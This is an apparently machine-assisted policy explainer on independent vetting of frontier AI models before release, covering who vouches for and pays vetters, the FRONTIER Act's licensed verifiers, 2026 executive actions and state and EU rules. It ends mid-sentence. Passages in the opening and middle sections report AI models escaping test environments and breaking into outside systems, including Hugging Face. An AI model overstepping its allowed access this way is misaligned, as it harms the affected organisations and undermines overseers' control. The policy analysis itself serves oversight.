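# Independent vetting of frontier AI models before release: who vouches for a model, who pays, and who answers for mistakes

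## What pre-release vetting is and who stands behind it

Pre-release vetting means examining an AI model to decide, or advise on, whether it should be released. The developer is the company that trains the model and wants to release it, and the vetter is the separate organisation that examines it. Vetters look at what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen. They also look at its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and checks on who holds an account that keep people from using those abilities.

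Proposals for vetting concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, defines them as models that equal or surpass the most advanced ones of the day, so the group changes with every advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, and Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot also develop such models. Lawmakers usually want a firmer definition and base it on the computing power used in training, which the developer knows before anybody tests the model. But computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 instead uses measured hacking ability, which is closer to the actual concern but requires somebody to test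 a model just to learn whether it needs vetting.

### What counts as release

Developers rarely release a model in one step. Staff first use it inside the company, and a chosen group of outside firms may then get limited access. The public gets access next, through an app or a paid connection. Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run a copy.

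When a model is vetted determines what vetting can prevent. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them and users can strip out the safeguards, so a vetter's mistake is permanent. With ordinary public access, where the weights stay private, the developer can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Several recent accidents began during use inside the company, even though that looks safest. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar testing incidents. A vetter who arrives a few weeks before the public launch is too late to prevent accidents like these.

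### Examiners and their questions

Developers test their own models and sometimes withhold a release because of the results. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because internal testing had found that the model fell short of safety standards. Outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of the result.

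A contractor supplies outside staff, but the developer stays in charge. It picks the firm, pays it, sets the task and can end the arrangement. An independent third party chooses its own methods, can publish what it finds and does not depend on the developer's fees for its income. Most vetters fall between the two. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) noted that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit evaluator, takes no fees from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models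 give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Financial independence does not give evaluators bargaining power either. NPR found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its launch but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

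People who call for vetting may be asking any of three questions, each answered by a different kind of work. In the table, a "framework" is the document in which a developer says which dangers it will test for and what it will do when it finds them.

| Question | What the vetter examines | What a favourable answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model safe to release? | The model, with and without its safeguards | Whether the tests anticipated how people will really use it |
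| Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Records, staff, internal controls | Whether the framework is strict enough |
| Is that framework good enough? | The framework, against some outside standard | Whether the company keeps to it |

Whether a developer followed its own framework is a separate question from whether its model is safe. A developer can follow a weak framework fully, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model, or skip half its procedures and release a harmless one. Anyone who commissions an examination or reads its report should therefore first establish which question the vetter took on. Whether a model is safe is the hardest to settle. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about untested settings. Compliance with a framework is easier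 to check, which may be one reason companies and governments readily agree to audits of it.

### The sponsor

A stranger has little reason to trust a vetter's opinion unless somebody stands to lose if it is wrong. Investors have long faced this problem when a company first sells shares to the public, because they know little about the company and have good reason to doubt what it says about itself. A bank goes through the books, questions the managers and puts its name to the sale. The bank hopes to sell many more companies' shares, so selling bad ones damages its reputation, and in many countries investors can also sue it over a false prospectus. Some stock exchanges call this bank the sponsor.

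In AI vetting, the sponsor is the party that appoints, pays or vouches for a vetter, and that may bear loss or blame if the vetter is wrong. Sometimes vetter and sponsor are the same body. The comparison with the bank also suggests a risk of conflicts of interest, because the company pays the bank, which usually earns its fee only if the sale goes through. The comparison is imperfect, since investors choose to buy the shares and can read the prospectus first, whereas a model that helps someone shut down a hospital's computers harms people who never bought anything from the developer. They cannot punish a careless vetter by taking their business elsewhere.

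Five arrangements are on offer, and they differ mainly in who plays the sponsor:

- a private verifier that the developer chooses and pays, in most proposals under a government licence (such a firm is an independent verification organisation, or IVO);
- an industry body that the developers fund together, whose members share the embarrassment when one of them fails;
- a government agency, with public money and the authority of the state behind it;
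- a donor-funded group such as METR, which depends on philanthropists and on its own good name;
- an insurer, which covers the developer's losses and so pays when a model does harm.

### How vetting became urgent in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model Mythos to the public for the time being, after its own tests found that Mythos could discover and exploit security holes across the digital economy. It instead gave access to a small coalition of firms, including Amazon and Google, so that they could repair defences first (Lyons, 2026, *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*). No law required Anthropic to test the model, withhold it from the public or give these firms early access.

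Within weeks officials in Washington were discussing a formal review of new models. In early May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give it early access to their models, and that it had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. All five developers took part voluntarily.

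Trump signed the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. The final text gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified test of models' ability to attack computer systems and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA designates models above a threshold on the test as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model meets the designation, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with the government to select the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

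The 30 days end when the model is released to those partners, and public release comes later. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a law firm's briefing, points out that the practical delay to the open market can exceed 30 days; the original proposal was for 90. The classified test covers only hacking ability, so the designation does not take into account a model's knowledge of biology or its tendency to deceive its operators. The order also gives the government no new power to refuse a release, and its text rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

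In practice, the government soon went beyond the text. After the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to end public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress describes the result as de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done*, a June essay on Hyperdimensional by former Trump White House staffer Dean Ball, does too. Ball notes at the start that the views are not OpenAI's. The label is hard to dispute as a description of how GPT-5.6 reached the public. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write any power to restrict a model into law, with disclosure and access to the courts, and considers the FRONTIER Act, a bill already introduced, an early attempt.

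The review programme is harder to judge because its rules are secret. The agencies met their deadline, and on 4 August officials went through the framework with developers at the White House. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that the administration had no plans to publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government replied on 30 October that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure. The article describes an index of the records, posted by Protect Democracy, that lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Outsiders therefore cannot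 check whether the government applied the framework properly to any given model.

The accord of 29 September is a different kind of instrument. It followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia under the title "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. Each company should have four layers of control:

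1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they uncover.

Trump called the document "morally binding". It contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) observed.

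On a strict reading, the accord does not provide for pre-release vetting. The external auditor assesses a company's controls, which mostly shows whether the company does what it has promised, and none of the four layers requires a verdict on a model before its launch. Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably apply.

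### Arguments over intermediaries and approval

Few people can test a frontier model well, and most of them work for the companies that build these models. That scarcity is the main argument for a specialist intermediary. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, which also holds nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. An outside body can bring together some of the remaining experts to test models from several developers. Hatheway wants a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing resources and stable funding, to test models before and after release and publish the results.

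Supporters also hope that an intermediary will be quicker than a government department. A private body can rewrite its tests without a rule-making procedure, which matters because a safety standard written in June could be irrelevant by September, by the Hyperdimensional essay's estimate. But adding another party also takes time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes placing federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, between developers and the agencies that decide. It acknowledges that this would take extra time and resources, but calls them manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. There is little experience with frontier models to show which route is faster.

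Of the arguments for independent vetting, distance from politics has the most support from the events of 2026. The director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models cross it, and the Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside can catch an error. CAISI lost a newly appointed director after four days, amid reports that White House officials disliked his past ties to Anthropic. By November its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. No such case has come to light, but the published rules would not prevent one.

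Using intermediaries does not fully remove politics from vetting, because a government that licenses vetters, or merely decides whose reports to read, can still favour the ones it likes. Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials long distrusted the evaluators best suited to the work because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Eastland also reported that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

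Other critics oppose any approval step, whoever runs it. Lyons, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, distinguishes risk, where one can estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where one cannot even list the possibilities. He argues that a language model, unlike a drug with fixed chemical properties, meets a nearly endless range of inputs and uses, and that even its developer cannot predict all its failures. He therefore thinks a safety certificate offers false comfort. He would leave safety to developers and rely on lawsuits after the fact to keep them careful.

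This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe without qualification, but a weaker one against narrower findings. Anthropic found Mythos's hacking ability in tests before release, and Lyons himself cites the episode as an example of responsible conduct. A competent vetter with the same access could have run the same tests, and the public would not have had to rely on the company to act on the results.

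Delay has a more definite financial cost. The Hyperdimensional essay explains that developers earn back a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the few months after launch, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 30-day review could take up a quarter of it, though developers lose less when competitors have to wait too. For GPT-5.6, twelve days passed between the limited launch and the reported clearance. Ball adds that delay also hinders safety work, because developers improve safeguards by observing very large numbers of users, which they can't do in a closed trial. A limited release provides some of that experience, but partners whom a government and a developer have picked for their trustworthiness are unlikely to attack the safeguards as hard as strangers would.

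Approval may also protect established companies. Large developers can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups, and Lyons notes that economists were less surprised than most when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Setting the threshold at the frontier weakens this objection, since a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it examined. Unequal knowledge of the rules is a more serious problem. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials previewed the White House's framework with selected companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House in September to publish it. The exclusion was not total, since Fortune reported that a variety of smaller companies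 attended the August meeting. But a developer that has never seen the criteria cannot design a model or its safeguards to meet them, even if the review itself is cheap.

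## Private verifiers chosen and paid by the developer

Of the five arrangements, lawmakers have worked out the licensed private verifier, or IVO, in by far the most detail.

### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the underlying idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into workable rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies answerable to nobody outside. Their remedy is to have private regulators compete for business, in four steps:

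1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a ceiling on the accident rate of self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators devise ways of reaching that outcome and apply for a licence.
3. Every company in the sector must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government checks whether each regulator's clients achieve the outcome, and withdraws the licence of a regulator whose clients do not.

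A private regulator that finds a quicker or cheaper test wins clients, so investors have a reason to fund research into testing. The danger is that companies will choose whichever regulator demands the least. Only the government's check on outcomes prevents this, so the scheme works only as well as the government can measure those outcomes.

Road accidents are common enough to count, but catastrophes caused by AI are, one hopes, very rare, so a government would learn very little about a private regulator from five years without one. Suppose the government will tolerate one catastrophe per hundred developer-years, and the regulator oversees two developers for five years. If catastrophes occur at a constant rate, a regulator that exactly meets the target has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record over that time. A regulator whose clients are five times as dangerous still has a 61 per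 cent chance.

It therefore has to judge the regulators' methods instead of their results, which requires some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Judging a plan is still easier than writing one, particularly when there are rival plans to compare. Near misses, such as the models that escaped from test environments in 2026, also provide evidence without a disaster.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps the licensed private bodies but makes certification voluntary. If a developer opts in, the law protects it from suits over harm that its customers cause by misusing the model. The developer loses that protection if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully, or if the private body withdraws the certificate. The government can revoke the licence of a private body that ignores violations.

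Whether developers would join depends on how much they fear being sued. A rich company with many customers has a lot to lose in court and would probably find certification worth the price. A developer that has few assets, or expects to win in court anyway, gains little from the protection and can stay out, however dangerous its model. Hadfield and Clark's compulsory version avoids this gap, but it needs a legislature willing to impose a duty on the industry.

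### State experiments

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, turned the idea into a model law that states can adapt. It also backed the first serious attempt at legislation, California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. An early version would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies for three years at a time, and would have given developers certified by those bodies a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill failed, but the federal bill discussed below includes several of the same grounds for withdrawing a designation, such as a misleading plan, loss of independence and obsolete methods.

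Connecticut went further and adopted a pilot programme with up to five IVOs. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked the state's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that it would fragment regulation. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Virginia has chosen to study IVOs first.

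Five verifiers are enough to try out different methods side by side. But a state can protect a developer only under its own law, and frontier developers sell the same model in every state. They may not find one state's certificate worth a thorough examination, which is a practical argument for a federal program.

### Who and what the FRONTIER Act covers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, brought the idea to Congress on 23 July 2026 with the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). The bill groups developers into tiers by size, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it. The bill's revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

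| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A public report on each new model, at or before deployment; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | A published safety framework, which the developer must follow; registration; an annual compliance audit |
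| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said that the bill concerns only a "handful of companies" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That spares start-ups, but the thresholds measure a company's size and only indirectly the danger of its models. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI and earned $1 billion would not need an IVO, whatever its models could do. The official in charge may raise the thresholds by regulation but cannot lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

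The bill concerns itself only with catastrophic risk, which it defines by the size of the harm and by how the harm comes about. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property (a fall in share prices does not count). The model must contribute materially to it in one of three ways:

- by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
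- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude many harms. A model that helped swindlers defraud a million people of $2,000 each would do $2 billion of damage, but probably in a million separate incidents. An IVO could give a developer a clean report without examining fraud or a chatbot's effect on troubled teenagers. Readers of such a report need to know that these harms were outside its scope.

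### The test of benefits against risk

An IVO must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as safeguards good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The natural way to put this into numbers is as a comparison of expected values:

Σ (probability of each benefit × its size) > Σ (probability of each catastrophe × its size)

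If a developer expects $200 billion of benefits from a model that carries a 1 per cent chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the model passes because the benefits exceed the expected loss of $100 billion. If the expected benefits doubled, the model would still pass with almost a 4 per cent chance of the same catastrophe. The test therefore sets no fixed limit on risk and permits more of it as models become more useful.

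The definition also requires no further reduction in risk once the benefits outweigh it. If the developer in the example could halve the risk for $10 million, it would not have to. British workplace safety law is stricter, because an employer must keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

The test has a sensible purpose, since a rule against any catastrophic risk would forbid every frontier model, including one that might cure diseases, and any fixed limit would be hard to justify. But it requires vetters to estimate benefits as well as risks, and organisations such as METR and SecureBio measure dangerous abilities rather than forecast a product's contribution to medicine or economic growth. The developer knows most about the expected benefits but has an incentive to overestimate them. The bill also leaves open how to weigh deaths against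 money, and whether profits for the developer's shareholders can offset risks to people who never use the model. Lyons' distinction between risk and uncertainty matters here too, because the answer depends on the probability of a catastrophe, for which nobody has good figures.

### Getting a licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs and would have 180 days from enactment to write the rules for doing so. An applicant submits a plan that sets out:

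- the benchmarks, metrics and methods by which it will judge a developer;
- how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer has made them;
- how it will keep its methods up to date as the technology changes;
- which subcontractors it will use, and how well qualified its own staff and theirs are.

Before granting the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary must also find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses meet the test of benefits against risk. Panels of experts on particular dangers can advise on both findings. This is Hadfield and Clark's division of labour, in which the state sets the goal and the private body proposes the means. Because rare catastrophes are hard to observe, the bill has the government judge the plan in advance.

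Most of the rules on conflicts of interest have yet to be written. The Under Secretary must require IVOs to disclose their sources of funding and revenue and to audit the ties of their own staff and leaders. But the developer "retains" its IVO, so the examined company chooses its examiner and presumably pays it, which creates a conflict of interest. The text bans fees that depend on the result for the firms that carry out the annual compliance audit, but not for IVOs, so the drafters evidently knew about the problem and left it to the regulations.

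The bill does little to establish the office that is to do all this, as an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, complains. It creates the Under Secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, in a line of the definitions and provides no budget or staff. Developers' registration fees may cover only the cost of running the register. Yet the office would have to write three sets of rules in its first 180 days, judge technical plans, review every incident report that a developer files and decide when an IVO has failed. A regulatory market depends on the government's own check to stop verifiers from competing on leniency, and an understaffed office could not carry out that check.

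### The assessment

A very large developer must hire an IVO within a year of the first licence being issued to an IVO with room for a client. The bill sets no deadline for issuing that licence. Even if the Under Secretary wrote the rules in 180 days and issued such a licence the same day, a developer could wait until nearly 18 months after enactment to hire an IVO.

Once hired, the IVO examines the developer's safety framework, its governance, and how it monitors and responds to risks. The developer must give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The assessment covers models used inside the company as well as released ones, which is important given the accidents of 2026. In July, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that used an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu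 Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered this one.

The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. Each report sets off a short exchange:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. A senior official of the IVO signs it and certifies that it is accurate and omits nothing material.
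2. Within 14 days the developer tells the IVO what it has done, or intends to do, about each recommended correction.
3. Within another 7 days the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer files its own account with the Under Secretary, with the IVO's opinion included, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to send a supplemental report. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order.

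A developer can receive a damning report and openly decline to follow its recommendations without being fined. The fines, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply to developers that hire no IVO, refuse access, file nothing or misrepresent the facts. The Under Secretary could close some of this gap through the licensing rules, which must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory. Until those rules exist, the pressure on the developer comes from publicity and from the government's knowledge of the report.

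### No approval before release

The bill's main limitation for pre-release vetting is that it never requires a developer to wait for the IVO before launching a model. The IVO assesses the developer's arrangements for managing risk on its own schedule. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June 2026 and by late September was deciding whether to release Astra 6.1. Both decisions could have fallen between two six-monthly reports. An IVO that noticed a worrying new ability could send a supplemental report, but the developer could release the model before the IVO noticed or reported it.

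Parts of the bill read as if the IVO did certify models. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence when "models verified by the IVO" fail the test. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must also find that the plan will ensure the safety of the models the IVO assesses. Yet the bill's definition of an assessment mentions only the framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation, so an IVO could perhaps satisfy it with documents and interviews, without testing any models. That would risk its licence, and the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments could prohibit it.

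A large developer's framework must explain how it uses a third party to assess whether a model will exceed the developer's risk thresholds and whether the safeguards work. The developer must also use the results of its risk assessments to decide whether to deploy the model. Because the developer has to follow its own framework, it must in effect have some outside testing done. But it picks the tester and, unless regulations set these terms, decides what the tester examines and how much time the tester gets.

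The other is the public report due at or before deployment, in which the developer must state how far it used third parties to assess the model. "Deployment" includes a limited release to outside partners, and publishing a model's weights counts as a change that requires a new report. Readers could at least see which models no third party had assessed.

As introduced, the bill would also have prevented states from requiring that models be vetted for catastrophic risks before release. It barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The ban expressly covered any requirement that a developer obtain certification or other approval as a condition of release.

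### How an IVO loses its licence

The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence on any of six findings: its plan is misleading; it has departed from the plan badly enough to impair its work; it has lost its independence from the industry; the technology has made its methods obsolete; it has failed in its other legal duties; or the models it verified fail the test of benefits against risk.

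The IVO has a defence to this last charge if it can prove two things. It must show that it identified the relevant flaw in a report and recommended corrections that would have been adequate. It must also show that the failure resulted from the developer's refusal to make those corrections, not from any shortcoming in its own work.

Suppose an IVO reports in March that a developer's account checks are too weak to keep out criminals, and recommends verifying the identity of anyone who asks for advanced hacking help. The developer declines, and in July a gang uses the model to shut down a power grid. The IVO keeps its licence if identity checks would have stopped the gang. It loses the licence if it never examined the account checks, or if it found the weakness but recommended too mild a remedy.

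This gives the IVO good reason to investigate thoroughly and put its findings in writing, even when they displease its client. The threat matters more because the bill makes a licensed IVO almost immune from lawsuits, whereas Ball's proposal and SB 813 protected the developer. It could also lead to defensive reporting, in which an IVO lists every conceivable weakness so that it can later show it had reported whichever one turns out to matter. Having to recommend an adequate remedy for each flaw limits this, though an IVO could also recommend excessive remedies.

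The small number of firms may be the larger problem. With only a handful of very large developers, there may be work for three or four IVOs, each earning much of its income from one or two clients. Revoking one licence would then remove a substantial part of the country's verification capacity and leave developers with few alternatives, so an Under Secretary might hesitate to do it even on clear grounds. The drafters seem to have been unsure that a market would form at all. The deadline for hiring an IVO begins to run only when one with spare capacity exists, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, must report each year on how many IVOs there are, what keeps others out and how independent they are.

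### The separate compliance audit

The annual compliance audit applies to many more companies than the IVO's review, since it starts at the "large" tier. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework, describes any departures and assesses its internal controls. The IVO judges whether the framework itself is strict enough. Only very large developers need both examinations, so for other large developers, only the government's minimum requirements prevent a weak framework.

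The auditor needs no licence, but it must have demonstrated competence and experience, and have people who understand frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. Because the audit doesn't depend on a licensing system, it would begin sooner, a year after enactment for companies already in the tier. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Like the IVO's assessment, the audit follows a set schedule that isn't tied to model releases.

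### From the June draft to the end of the Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Besides frontier models, the draft covered the workforce, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It already included IVOs and outside audits. The July bill kept these, dropped most of the rest, and made three changes that matter for vetting.

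The GAAIA discussion draft would have given CAISI a firm legal basis and tasked it with developing voluntary standards for AI security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The July bill does not mention CAISI. It gives the powers it creates to a new Under Secretary, which sets up a second office in the same department as the one that has tested frontier models.

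The July bill also dropped the draft's whistleblower protection, which the LessWrong essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the draft's best-considered part. The essay notes that an employee can still report an incident confidentially but would have no protection from being fired for it. The omission also weakens the IVOs, because a verifier depends on staff who are willing to tell it what is missing from the records.

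The third change was to the limits on state law. The draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that had already brought Trahan considerable criticism, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. The July version covers fewer subjects but has no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the kind of law the provision targets.

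Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, and the House referred it to two committees on the day of its introduction. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, was pressing for a committee to take it up in September and wanted to add rules on containing models during tests. Trahan was still rewriting the bill in late November. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version, which would change the limit on state laws so that states lost only their weaker rules and could keep stricter ones. Her office promised the full text for later, according to Targeted News Service.

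*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version of the bill would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Bills that have not become law lapse when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so this one would almost certainly have to be reintroduced in a House with a Democratic majority.

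The sponsors may then face a competing bill from Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January and is drafting his own legislation on testing, audits and disclosure. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an advocate of outside auditing, wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That would go further than the FRONTIER Act's tiers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), compulsory rules on frontier models have support in both parties, but their scope and timing are uncertain while one party holds Congress and the other the White House.

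### Rules already in force or adopted

Several jurisdictions have acted ahead of Congress. None has created a federal-style system of IVOs with an assessment every six months, and only the European rules provide for outside examination of a model before release.

| Rule | Outside examination | Tied to a model's release? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audit of large frontier developers, from 2028 | No |
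| California SB 53 | None required; developers disclose what they do | No |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluation of the model, with two exceptions | Yes, for developers that signed |

Illinois was the first state to make independent audits compulsory, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit checks the company rather than each model, so a developer could release several models between audits and the auditor would learn about them afterwards. If Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act in its July form, the federal compliance audit would probably have replaced the Illinois one and might have begun earlier.

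California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using outside assessors. A developer can meet this requirement even if its approach involves very little outside assessment. When it releases a new model, it must also disclose how far third parties were involved in evaluating it. A summer 2025 version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and prompt incident reports. Neither law requires outside inspection, though both make it easier to catch a developer in a false statement.

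The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories to assess a model's most serious risks before they put it on the European market, and to have qualified independent evaluators carry out some of the testing. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

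A signatory may skip outside evaluators in two cases, one of which is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the full process. This makes sense for a small update, and saves scarce evaluators from repeating work. But the developer makes the comparison first, and an outside evaluator is often needed to determine whether the new model is as safe as the earlier one.

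A developer may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it has searched early and in good faith, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify the absence of outside evaluators in its report to the EU's AI Office. So few organisations can test a frontier model that this exception could apply quite often, and a developer in a hurry has little reason to help create more of them. Even when outside evaluators take part, the developer makes the final decision on release.

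## Vetting by an industry body, a government agency or a donor-funded group

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would choose its own verifier, and nobody would have to approve a launch. Vetting by an industry body, a government agency or a donor-funded group would change who chooses the verifier, and some versions would give somebody the power to block a launch. These arrangements can be compared by who appoints and pays the vetter, who sets the standard, who can block a launch, and what happens if the vetter is wrong.

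### The Hassabis proposal

The chief executive of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed in July 2026 that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI. Industry would provide most of the money and the federal government would oversee the body. Vetting would go like this:

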